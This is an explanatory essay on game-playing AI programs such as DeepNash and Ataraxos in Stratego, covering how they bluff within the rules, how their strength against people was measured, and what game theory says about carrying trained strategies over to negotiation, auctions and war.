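Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game against five professionals at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) puts its winnings at 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to twice the estimate. Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by opening the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, and many players regard it as a beginner's mistake.

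### DeepNash's bluffs and trades

A poker player can bluff with a single bet, while a Stratego player bluffs by making a piece behave like a different one. This usually takes several moves because opponents judge a hidden piece by what it does over time, such as whether it threatens an enemy piece, runs away from one, passes up a chance to attack, or moves up to protect a neighbour.

Competitive rules prevent a weak piece that poses as a strong one from chasing an enemy piece in circles for the rest of the game. A piece may not cross the same line between two squares on more than three consecutive turns, and a player who is chasing an enemy piece generally may not repeat a position from earlier in the chase.

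DeepNash was making a chase of this kind when it passed off a Scout as a Marshal and won a Spy. Perolat and colleagues describe another game in which DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the enemy Marshal, as a player would with a Spy. A few moves later DeepNash captured a Lieutenant (rank 5), which could otherwise have taken the Scout and exposed the bluff.

The same researchers describe how DeepNash gave up pieces for information. In the game where it was a Major and a Colonel down but still put its chance of winning at around 70%, it had located five of the opponent's seven highest-ranked pieces: the Marshal, the General, one Colonel and two Majors.

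DeepNash also kept its own pieces' identities hidden, even when that meant passing up a capture. In one position its General could have captured a Captain (rank 6), but DeepNash did not consider the move. Perolat and colleagues think this was probably because hiding the General's identity was worth more than capturing the Captain. Once the opponent knows where the General is, they can hunt it with the Marshal and keep their weaker pieces out of its way.

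Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) mentions an easier form of concealment, leaving a piece where it is. Six of a player's 40 pieces are Bombs, which can't move, so at the start an enemy piece chosen at random has a 15% chance of being one. If 20 pieces have since moved and none has left the board, all six Bombs must be among the other 20, and each of those has a 30% chance of being one. A Marshal that hasn't moved therefore looks increasingly like a Bomb as the pieces around it advance.

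These positions show that DeepNash could bluff and trade material for information, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they provide little evidence of how often it did so or how often it worked. Sacrifices are particularly hard to identify, because any piece that attacks a hidden enemy and loses uncovers information, even if the attack was a mistake. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that DeepNash had mastered "the targeted sacrifice of certain game pieces to uncover information". That claim would be better supported if the program's estimate of its winning chances had held steady or risen when it lost the piece. The 70% estimate offers some support, but it comes from one game and from the program itself.

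### Why DeepNash's first result overstated its strength

In April 2022 DeepNash played people on Gravon, an online games platform, and won 42 of the 50 games that Perolat and colleagues counted. DeepMind (2022) described the opponents as "the top expert human players on the Gravon games platform" and said that the 84% win rate had earned DeepNash an all-time top-three ranking there. Physics Today called the opponents "human experts", without the qualification about Gravon, and gave the 84% win rate in a sentence about "thousands of games", although the figure comes from only 50 games.

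Sokota and colleagues point out that most Stratego players had left Gravon by then. The site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players, and DeepNash's opponents were far below the top human level. A high rating against such opponents is poor evidence of skill, and DeepNash did not reach first place even on Gravon.

The opponents also had little reason to play their best. They didn't know that an official evaluation was under way or that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the odd blind spots that programs tend to have. They also didn't know that DeepNash's strategy was fixed. A player can safely repeat a trick that works against a fixed strategy, whereas a person would probably stop falling for it by the third time.

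The Ataraxos team had an interest in finding fault with the record of DeepNash, a rival program, but demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship support the team's criticism. DeepNash won 19 games against people and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos.

Luck could explain much of the fall from 84% to 68%, since the second figure comes from only 28 games. DeepNash's poor record against the highest-ranked players is more telling, and it was a mistake to treat the Gravon result as a measure of how DeepNash would do against the best. DeepNash was still good. According to The Decoder, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped to develop and evaluate it, had expected it to do well at a human world championship, and its 19 wins in 28 games partly support his prediction.

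### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues set their own program a much harder test by playing it against Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. George Franka, the only person to have played in every world championship since 1997, calls him "the best Stratego player ever".

The match was 20 games over three weeks on Strategus, the main website for competitive online Stratego. The team spread the games out so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare between them. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could keep using any weakness he found for the rest of the match. They paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Each player had 15 minutes per game and three free seconds per move.

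Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85%, and Niemeijer earned $1,300.

That score is especially lopsided for Stratego, where strong players have to randomise and take risks, and so lose to weaker ones more often than strong chess players do. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, told the researchers that margins at the top are very small. De Boer thought the arrangement was a large handicap for Ataraxos, since only Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next.

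If two players were equally good, the chance that a given one of them would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games is 17 in 65,536, or about 1 in 3,900. The researchers report this calculation but warn that it treats the games as independent, which they were not, because Niemeijer was changing his approach as he played. He may have lost some games because he was experimenting to find a weakness.

Niemeijer failed to find a weakness big enough to turn the match, which is decent evidence that Ataraxos is hard for a person to exploit. It is weaker evidence about exploitability in the strict sense, which assumes an opponent who knows the entire policy, because Niemeijer saw only 20 games.

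The team then took Ataraxos to the 2025 world championship, where anyone attending could play it. It won 38 games and lost 2. DeepNash's 19 wins and 9 losses came from demonstration games at the same event two years earlier. These results offer the closest comparison between the two programs, but it is a rough one because the opponents may have been different and nobody had much at stake.

Games against older bots would not have shown whether Ataraxos or DeepNash was stronger. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 games out of 100 against each of five Stratego bots, and DeepMind had reported win rates above 97% for DeepNash against bots. Sokota and colleagues call their benchmark against the five bots useful only as a sanity check.

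### How Ataraxos plays

The most reliable information on Ataraxos's style is about its setups, because the researchers could estimate how often its setup network puts each piece on each square. It encloses its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, an enemy piece that reaches the Flag can capture it without a Miner having to clear the Bombs first. Sometimes leaving the Flag open probably helps because an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure the Flag is behind them.

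Players also noticed that, compared with people, Ataraxos more often puts its strong pieces at or near the front, places Bombs in the third and fourth rows, and hides its Flag in a back corner, where people consider it difficult to defend. Its setups also have a less predictable structure than human ones.

The evidence on the moves themselves comes only from players, who told the team that Ataraxos's pieces were harder to read than a human player's. A player can make pieces harder to read by advancing strong and weak ones at similar rates. Suppose a hidden piece is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a player advances 80% of strong pieces and 20% of weak ones, an opponent who sees the piece advance can be 80% sure it is strong. If the player advances 55% and 45% instead, the opponent can be only 55% sure. The second approach gives away much less, but it leaves more strong pieces idle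 and puts more weak ones in danger.

Part of the explanation may be that the move network has the information it needs to avoid bluffs that a piece's history has already contradicted. For each of its own hidden pieces, it receives the probability that the piece is a Marshal, a Bomb and so on, as judged by an opponent who knows only what the rules exclude. It also receives a record of threats, retreats and declined attacks that includes its own pieces. DeepNash needed a hand-written rule to avoid such bluffs.

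The players' comments on bluffing are vague. They said Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider far too risky. This would be expected if people bluff too much in some situations and too little in others. But it is also possible that a few of Ataraxos's bluffs are unsound and that it wins in spite of them.

It also keeps its Scouts until late in the game. One possible reason is that a Scout's chance of finding the Marshal rises as fewer hidden pieces remain. Early on, a Scout that attacks one of 40 hidden pieces at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the Marshal. When only ten hidden pieces are left and the Marshal is among them, the chance is 1 in 10. A late Scout can also act on its discovery more easily, since fewer pieces block its way and it can cross the board in one move.

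AtaraxosAI's online archive *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all 20 match games. In game 11, as in other games where it estimates that pressing on would lose on average, Ataraxos accepts a draw during the opening. Human players are less willing to settle so early and found this unusual. A draw scores 0 in training, so if the program estimates that every way of advancing is worth, say, −0.1 on average, it does better by moving pieces about harmlessly until the 200-move limit ends the game.

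When Ataraxos is behind, it stalls and pesters the opponent to slow their progress, which some players consider rude. Others called its gambles arrogant, meaning that they showed the opponent too little respect. These complaints are probably more about etiquette than strategy, since a program trained only on the result of the game would not have learned to be polite.

Players also told the team that Ataraxos feels "preternaturally lucky". Its gambles seem to pay off, and its opponents seem to respond in ways that help it. Good mixed strategies can produce this impression without any luck. In the first betting game, where the bet equals the pot, one bet in three is a bluff. A caller who plays perfectly will still lose two calls out of three, and will also fold to some bluffs. That caller might naturally think the bettor always has the right card.

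Bluffing seems to be only part of why Ataraxos beats people. Besides its bluffing, the players praised its long-term positioning, its defence, its punishment of mistakes, and its ability to turn good positions into wins and bad ones into draws. A program could do much of this well without misleading anyone.

These contributions are hard to separate using the match records. In the betting game at equilibrium, bluffs only break even and their benefit appears in the winning hands, so someone reviewing the results hand by hand would conclude that the bluffs contributed nothing. Similarly, in Stratego, a Scout's bluff in one game may persuade an opponent to attack a real Marshal in the next.

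Replaying the match without the bluffs could show how much worse the whole strategy became, but not how much each bluff contributed. Ataraxos makes the same advance with a Scout as a bluff and with its Marshal as a real threat. If it stopped advancing with Scouts, its opponents could read every advance as a threat, and its Marshal would lose value too.

### Barrage Stratego

Sokota and colleagues say that Barrage, the version with eight pieces a side, demands more risk-taking, bluffing and sandbagging (making a strong position look weak) than standard Stratego. They arranged four 50-game series between their Barrage agent and three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. They told the players beforehand that the agent would not adapt.

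The belief model was still training when the first three series began, so the team used the move network without search. They added search for the fourth series, against Niemeijer, because he had lost to the network without search by the smallest margin.

| Opponent | World rank | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score, with draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | No | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
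| Sébastien Crot | 3 | No | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | No | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Across all 200 games, Ataraxos won 122, lost 64 and drew 14, for a score of 64.5%. Luck is very unlikely to explain the whole record, but it could easily explain the first series against Niemeijer. A player only as good as Niemeijer would win at least 26 of the 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time.

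In the three series without search, the program never sampled possible enemy arrangements or looked ahead, so any bluffing and concealment came directly from the move network. Playing this way, it clearly beat two of the world's best players and finished slightly ahead of the best player.

Ataraxos beat Niemeijer by a smaller margin in Barrage than in the full game, where it scored 85%. The program may be relatively weak at bluffing, which matters more in Barrage. Single games of Barrage also depend more on chance, which would pull the score towards 50% even if the program bluffed perfectly. And with only eight pieces a side, a program that plays patiently has less time to profit from its positional skill. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

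Niemeijer's score fell from 45% in the first series to 33% in the second, even though he had already played 50 games against the same setup network and a very similar style of play. The researchers conclude that search made Ataraxos substantially stronger. Search probably helped, as it had in their tests of the full game, but a change of 12 percentage points between two series of 50 games could be due to chance.

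## What game theory promises once the rules or payoffs change

Ataraxos beat Niemeijer although he could adapt to its play and it could not adapt to his. Game theory explains how this is possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy. The short proof shows which conditions a negotiation or a military campaign would have to meet for the same guarantee to apply.

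### The guarantee and its proof

Write f(x, y) for what the first player earns on average by using strategy x against an opponent who uses strategy y. Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent earns −f(x, y). Suppose that x₀ and y₀ form an equilibrium, and write v for f(x₀, y₀), which theorists call the value of the game. Then, for every x and every y,

f(x, y₀) ≤ v ≤ f(x₀, y).

The left half holds because the first player cannot gain by changing strategy alone. The right half holds because the opponent cannot either, and the first player loses only what the opponent gains. So a player who uses x₀ earns at least v on average against any opponent. No strategy can guarantee more, since an opponent who uses y₀ holds the first player to v or less on average. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, credits John von Neumann with the first proof, in 1928, that such a pair exists in any game with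 finitely many choices, provided the players may randomise.

In the original betting game, v is 0.75 for the bettor, who bluffs with half of the losing hands. The bettor doesn't need to know whether the caller always folds or always calls, because the bettor earns the same amount either way. Against a caller who always folds, the bettor earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. Against one who always calls, the bettor earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

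If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player follows. A player's strategy from any of them guarantees that player the same minimum expected payoff, so two programs that learned equilibrium strategies separately don't need to agree on an equilibrium before playing each other.

The guarantee holds on average, so a player can still lose a match through bad luck, and v may itself be a loss if the game favours the other side. It also depends on f, the payoffs the modeller wrote down. If every real payoff is within ε of the modelled one, x₀ still secures at least v − ε, so small errors in the payoffs do limited harm. But the inequalities cover only the strategies that the model includes.

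### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

The proof uses the zero-sum condition once, to conclude that the first player does not lose if the opponent does not gain. Without that step, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it.

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses a standard example in which two people want to attend a concert together but must choose separately between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first earns 3 and the second 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the first earns 2 and the second 3. If they choose differently, both earn nothing.

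There are two equilibria, one where both people choose Bach and one where both choose Stravinsky. But if the first person follows the Bach equilibrium and the second follows the Stravinsky one, both get nothing. The first person could have secured 1.2 on average by choosing Bach 40% of the time, which earns 0.4 × 3 if the other chooses Bach and 0.6 × 2 if the other chooses Stravinsky. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, make the general point that when players follow different equilibria, they can end up with less than each could have secured alone.

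Self-play could easily hide this problem. An agent that practises against a copy of itself will usually choose the same concert as the copy and score well, and its training record will not show that a stranger might prefer the other concert.

A game with only one equilibrium can have a different problem. Sorin discusses a game from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

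| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, the column player chooses Left a third of the time, and the row player averages 2/3. But if the column player always chooses Right, the row player's equilibrium strategy averages only 1/2. Choosing Top a third of the time instead guarantees an average of 2/3 whatever the column player does. Sorin sees no strong argument for the equilibrium strategy when the players meet only once, since it is riskier and its average payoff at equilibrium is no higher.

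The safer strategy is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. In two-player zero-sum games, maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same, but in other games they can differ, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that players can work out a maximin strategy from their own payoffs, without knowing what the other side wants. They also prove that in some games two maximin players both do better than they would in any equilibrium. This result still holds when the payoffs change slightly, so it isn't limited to a few exceptional games.

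Zero-sum training has a legitimate use outside zero-sum games. A team could give its agent the real payoffs and train it against an opponent whose only reward is the agent's loss. If the training worked, the agent would approach its maximin strategy, which guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the real opponent wants.

The guarantee may be worth very little. A buyer who cared only about hurting the seller would refuse every offer, so the most a seller can be sure of getting from a bargain is the value of not selling, which the seller already has.

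### Three or more players

Suppose three players each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player wins 1 from each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin, the players are in equilibrium and each wins zero on average.

Now suppose that one opponent always chooses heads and the other always chooses tails. The third player must match one of them, leaving the other as the odd one out, so the third player loses 1 every round. The opponents needn't have conspired, because their fixed choices and the third player's coin toss also form an equilibrium, in which neither opponent would gain by switching. The payoffs still add up to zero in every round, and tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy in both cases, but in the second case the player who does so always loses.

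In its announcement of Pluribus, Facebook AI gives the example of the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equal spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes one independently, they are unlikely to end up equally spaced.

Extra players and general-sum payoffs are closely related problems. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if the modeller adds a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the total of the other players' payoffs.

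An equilibrium strategy can still do well without the guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) report that an agent playing an exact equilibrium strategy beat a variety of realistic opponents in a three-player game with hidden information. Pluribus also won at six-player poker, but poker is a favourable case because its rules forbid players to collude. Players with identical interests can also be treated roughly as one side. Sokota and colleagues did this when they evaluated their *dou dizhu* agent, with one program playing the landlord and another playing both peasants. Planning is much harder when companies or countries may change sides partway through.

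### Moves that the model leaves out

Leaving a possible move out of a game's model can do far more damage than getting a payoff slightly wrong. Suppose that after a bet, the caller in the original betting game can pay an informant 0.2 to learn the bettor's hand, but the bettor was trained without this option in the game.

The bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands, so a third of the bets are bluffs. A caller who pays the informant 0.2 per bet wins 2 on each bluff and folds to the other bets, for an average gain of 2/3 − 0.2, or about 0.47 per bet. The bettor now earns 1 from each winning hand and loses 1 on each bluff, an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 per hand. That is less than the 0.75 that seemed guaranteed, and less than the 0.5 the bettor would have earned by never bluffing.

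A bettor who knew about the informant would bluff much less. If q is the share of bets that are bluffs, the caller is indifferent between folding and paying the informant when 2q = 0.2. Only one bet in ten should therefore be a bluff, which means bluffing with one losing hand in nine. More training in the old simulator would never have uncovered the weakness, because no opponent there could pay an informant.

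### Talk between the parties

Stratego programs mislead opponents by moving pieces. Negotiators also make statements, many of which have no direct effect on payoffs and cannot be checked. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

Cheap talk cannot change the players' equilibrium payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game, because either player can ignore the conversation and use the original equilibrium strategy, which still guarantees the same payoff. Training on such games alone therefore gives an agent no reason to make honest statements or believe them.

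*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender and a receiver whose interests partly overlap. The sender, who is better informed, gives the receiver a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

For example, suppose that a project's true cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Head office wants to grant exactly that amount, while the project manager wants 0.1 more than the true cost. If head office believed precise figures, the manager would simply add 0.1. But a vague report can be credible. Let "cheap" mean that the cost is below some cut-off k, and "expensive" that it is above. Head office then grants the middle of the reported range, which is k/2 or (1 + k)/2. A manager whose cost is exactly k must find the two grants equally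 good, so the amount that this manager wants must lie halfway between them:

k + 0.1 = (1 + 2k)/4, which gives k = 0.3.

The grants are 0.15 and 0.65. If the manager wants d more than the true cost, the cut-off is 1/2 − 2d. It reaches zero when d is 0.25, and at that value or above, head office learns nothing from the report. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under certain assumptions, talk conveys more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. A negotiator therefore has to judge how far the two sides' interests overlap, and Stratego offers no practice at that because its players' interests never overlap.

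According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work assumes either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie. If people can't lie, their silence can reveal what they are withholding. For example, if sellers with above-average goods prove their quality, buyers will assume that the silent sellers' goods are below average. The best of the silent sellers then have a reason to offer proof too, and the same reasoning applies to those who remain silent. Many real dealings fall between the two assumptions, because people can lie but may face consequences for it.

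### What a penalty does to the bluffing rate

The betting game can show the effect of such a penalty. The pot and the bet are again both 1. Without a penalty, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands and the caller calls half the time. Commercial law and the law of war both penalise some kinds of deception, so the variations below have real counterparts.

Suppose first that a bettor pays a fine of 2 to a regulator whenever the caller calls a bluff. A bluff still earns 1 if the caller folds, but it now loses 3 if the caller calls. The bettor is indifferent to bluffing when

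(1 − c) − 3c = 0, which gives c = 1/4.

The caller's payoffs have not changed, so the caller is still indifferent when 2q − (1 − q) = 0, where q is the share of bets that are bluffs. One bet in three should still be a bluff, and the bettor should still bluff with half of the losing hands. The fine instead cuts calling from a half to a quarter, because at equilibrium each side's rate is the one that keeps the *other* side indifferent. A called bluff now loses more, so the caller can call less often and still keep the bettor indifferent to bluffing.

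Now suppose that the bettor pays the 2 to the caller as damages. The bettor's equation is the same as before, so c is again 1/4. But calling a bluff now earns the caller 4, so the caller is indifferent when

4q − (1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 1/5.

Since q = b/(1 + b), the bettor should bluff with b = 1/4 of the losing hands, and damages cut both rates to a quarter.

The bettor faces the same payoffs under the fine and the damages, yet should bluff twice as often under the fine. **To work out how often to bluff, the bettor therefore needs to know what the other side gains from exposing a bluff, as well as the bettor's own penalties.** In business or war, the other side's gain is often secret.

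Finally, suppose a bluff can be fined whether or not the caller calls. If an auditor discovers one bluff in ten and imposes a fine of 12, the expected penalty per bluff is 1.2. A bluff can win at most the pot of 1, so bluffing loses money on average, however often the caller folds, and the bettor should stop. The caller can then fold to every bet.

A smaller penalty of this kind leaves the bluffing rate unchanged. If it is 0.8, and the money again goes to an outsider, the bettor is indifferent to bluffing when (1 − c) − c − 0.8 = 0, where c is the probability of a call. The caller then calls only a tenth of the time, but the bettor still bluffs with half of the losing hands. The bluffing rate stays at a half until the expected penalty reaches the size of the pot, and drops to zero above that.

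| Penalty | Losing hands to bluff with | How often to call | Bettor's average at equilibrium | Worst average if the bettor keeps bluffing with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fine of 2 to a regulator for a called bluff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Damages of 2 to the caller for a called bluff | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Expected penalty of 1.2 for every bluff | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

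The last column tests strategy transfer by showing the least that a bettor could earn by keeping the trained rate in the new setting. With damages, a caller who noticed the old rate would call every bet, and the bettor would average 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25, half of what the bettor could have earned by never bluffing.

The fine is the only case in which the old rate happens to remain correct, but it is no longer safe. Money now leaves the game, so the game is not zero-sum and the guarantee no longer holds. A caller who faces the old rate earns the same by calling as by folding, and could call every bet out of habit or spite at no cost. The bettor would then average 0.25 again. Bluffing with a quarter of the losing hands would secure 0.625 whatever the caller did, much as the safer strategy secured a fixed payoff in Aumann and Maschler's game.

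Game theory gives almost no support for reusing a trained bluffing rate after the penalties change, but it does support solving the equations again if someone knows both sides' new payoffs.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

In the betting game, every round starts with a fresh deal, so an exposed bluff reveals nothing about the next hand. But a company's costs or a government's resolve may stay the same for years, and each action gives rivals more evidence about those costs or that resolve.

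Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each market. If a competitor stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns a, where a is more than 1. If the competitor enters and the monopolist accepts it, the competitor earns b, where b is between 0 and 1, and the monopolist earns 0. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the monopolist loses 1 and the competitor earns b − 1, which is also a loss.

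The economist Reinhard Selten had already shown that threats should fail here if everyone knows these payoffs. In the last market, the monopolist has no later competitors to deter, so it will not fight and the competitor will enter. Fighting in the second-last market therefore cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson assumed that competitors see a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A weak monopolist can then bluff by fighting as a strong one would. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a competitor stays out if it thinks the probability that the monopolist is strong is higher than bⁿ, where n is the number of markets left. If b is 1/2, this threshold is 1/1,024 with ten markets left. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong is therefore enough to keep competitors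 out while more than ten markets remain.

The bluff weakens as fewer markets remain. Suppose b is 1/2 and the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong. With four markets left, the threshold is 1/16, so the competitor stays out. With three left, it is 1/8, so the competitor enters, and a weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3. The total probability of a fight is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. After seeing a fight, the next competitor puts the probability of a strong monopolist at 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, which is exactly its threshold for entering. In the last market, a weak monopolist never fights. The right rate of bluffing therefore depends on how many markets remain, and the monopolist can no longer bluff once it has given in to a competitor.

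Kreps and Wilson show that if competitors see any chance that a monopolist prefers fighting entrants to giving way, its average earnings per market approach a, the amount it earns when a competitor stays out, as the number of markets grows. If they see no chance, it earns 0. A modeller who rounded a probability of 0.001 down to zero would therefore expect every competitor to enter, when with enough markets nearly all of them would stay out.

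Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result for a firm that always loses money by fighting in any single market. Its potential competitors have only a slight suspicion that they have misunderstood how it behaves. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, the probability of an actual price war also goes to zero, but the probability that one would deter entry does not. This makes it harder to build a simulator from historical records, because a threat that works leaves few price wars to study. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut newcomers, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the aim was to deter later entrants.

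If the monopolist also has doubts about the competitor, both have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of chicken, in which each side keeps fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give in first. One side's losses are not the other's gains, so an AI trained on zero-sum games would stop fighting at the wrong time.

Reputation can also discourage bluffing, but it can make bluffing more common if the caller would also lose by exposing a bluff. Suppose that calling a bluff ends a business relationship from which the bettor would have earned another 2. For the bettor, this works like the fine of 2. But if the caller also loses 1 when the relationship ends, calling a bluff earns the caller only 1, and the caller is indifferent when q − (1 − q) = 0. Half of all bets can then be bluffs, so the bettor bluffs with every losing hand.

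### The case for training in a simulator

In each of these examples, a team could still put the informant, the fine or the whole series of markets into a simulator and train a new agent. The best theoretical argument for method transfer is that a team can train an agent on any situation it can simulate, even one that nobody could write down as a set of equations.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman and colleagues survey, is a well-developed version of this idea. Analysts begin with a simulator and a few strategies for each side. They run every combination many times, record the average payoffs in a table and solve the table for an equilibrium. Next they search, often with reinforcement learning, for a strategy that does better against that equilibrium. They add it to the table and repeat until they find no worthwhile improvement. The approach works with general-sum payoffs and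 with more than two players, although it doesn't restore the guarantee.

Researchers have used it to study auctions, financial markets and network defence. One group examined a simulated supply-chain tournament in which the trading programs had bought far too many supplies, and tested whether a higher storage charge would stop this. A higher charge reduced the purchases, but no reasonable charge solved the problem. The group got this practical answer without solving the full game on paper.

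Analysts can also bound the error that comes from running the simulator a finite number of times. If every payoff in the table is within ε of the simulator's true average, then at an equilibrium of the table no player could gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy in the table. For a table of 100 payoffs that each vary over a range of 1, analysts using one formula in the survey would need about 1,660 runs of each combination to be 95% sure that every estimate is within 0.05. Making the estimates ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs.

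These limits are often pessimistic. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) found that their algorithms produced accurate estimates more often than the theory predicted. In Wellman and colleagues' small auction example, 20 runs per combination could guarantee only that the estimated payoffs were within 5.63 of their true values, which was too loose to be useful. Yet a player could have gained only 0.01 by departing from the computed equilibrium.

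More runs of a game do not show the effect of a strategy that nobody has tried. The survey gives an example in which analysts add a game's four strategies to their model one at a time. When the model contains only the first, a player following its solution could gain 3 in the full game by switching to another strategy. This possible gain rises to 4 when the second strategy is added and to 5 with the third, then falls to zero with the fourth. Adding strategies to a model can therefore make its solution worse if an important one is still missing.

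Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that theory usually offers no strong link between a solution for a limited set of strategies and a solution for the full game, so analysts have to rely on experiments. They add that the full simulated game may itself simplify the one people care about. Running more simulations does not correct a simulator that misrepresents the real situation.

### Small and large worlds

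The statistician Leonard Savage drew a distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that helps show where this argument works. His theory of rational choice applies to what he called small worlds, in which a person can list everything that might happen and what each choice would then lead to. In a large world, the list is incomplete, and people have to deal with the missing possibilities as they arise. Savage thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess was too complicated for the complete analysis his theory describes.

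Chess has exact rules but far too many possible continuations for anyone to examine. Computers have largely overcome that difficulty, and Ataraxos has done so even with most of the opponent's pieces hidden. A picnic is complicated because it has no rulebook, and faster computers do not provide one. Game-playing programs are therefore strong evidence that the training method can work in very large games, but not that it can cope with possibilities nobody has listed.

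An online auction with published rules is close to a small world, because the organiser decides which bids are legal, when bidding closes and who pays what. Analysts still have to estimate what the goods are worth to each bidder, but they can vary those estimates and see whether the recommended strategy changes. There is therefore a good theoretical case for simulation-based training in such auctions.

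A merger negotiation is mostly a large world. Either side can bring in another bidder, talk to the press, or add something to the deal that nobody had mentioned. War is larger still, and omissions are more dangerous in a model of war than in a weather model because an enemy looks for moves the other side has not considered.

Network defence falls somewhere in between, because defenders can list their own machines and copy them fairly accurately but cannot list every method an attacker might invent. A trained agent could reasonably decide where to place a fixed number of decoys against known kinds of attack, while people watched for new ones.

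General-purpose AI models may make large worlds somewhat more manageable. Wellman and colleagues expect them to provide a new way to build game models. A language model playing the rival company in a simulated merger could propose moves that no programmer had thought of. The simulator would still need an outcome for each move and the value of that outcome to each side, and the penalty examples show how much the right amount of bluffing depends on those values.

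## Tests of game agents in other games and against unfamiliar opponents

Game theory supports retraining an agent for a new situation more than reusing it unchanged. Researchers have tried both, mostly in other games, where they can measure the results.

### Retraining for Hanabi and *dou dizhu*

The method behind Ataraxos has transferred well between games. Besides the Barrage agent that beat three world champions, Sokota and colleagues built agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two to five players build five stacks of coloured cards in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a teammate a limited hint, discards a card or tries to add one to a stack. A perfect score is 25. Players have no reason to bluff, but they must still infer hidden facts from what the others do.

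The team ran 10,000 games under each condition below. "With search" means that every player searched before moving.

| Players | Average score, no search | Average score, with search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

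The scores with search set a record for every number of players, and the two-player record took about a hundredth of the computing used for the previous one. But all the players in a game used the same trained policy. The scores show that copies of a program can interpret each other's hints, and they give little evidence of how well one copy would play with a human partner who has different habits.

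In *dou dizhu*, one player (the landlord) has a larger hand and plays against two peasants. The first side to empty a hand wins. The team played each of 10,000 deals twice, swapping the roles so that good cards favoured neither program. A score of zero would mean equal strength. Ataraxos scored 0.199 a deal against PerfectDou, the best earlier program, and 0.350 against PerfectDou's predecessor, DouZero, with standard errors of about 0.015. Without search, Ataraxos still scored 0.152 and 0.286, so most of the advantage came from training.

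Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants, but the evidence for this is thin. Against opponents without search, adding search gained 0.120 for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, each with a standard error of nearly 0.04.

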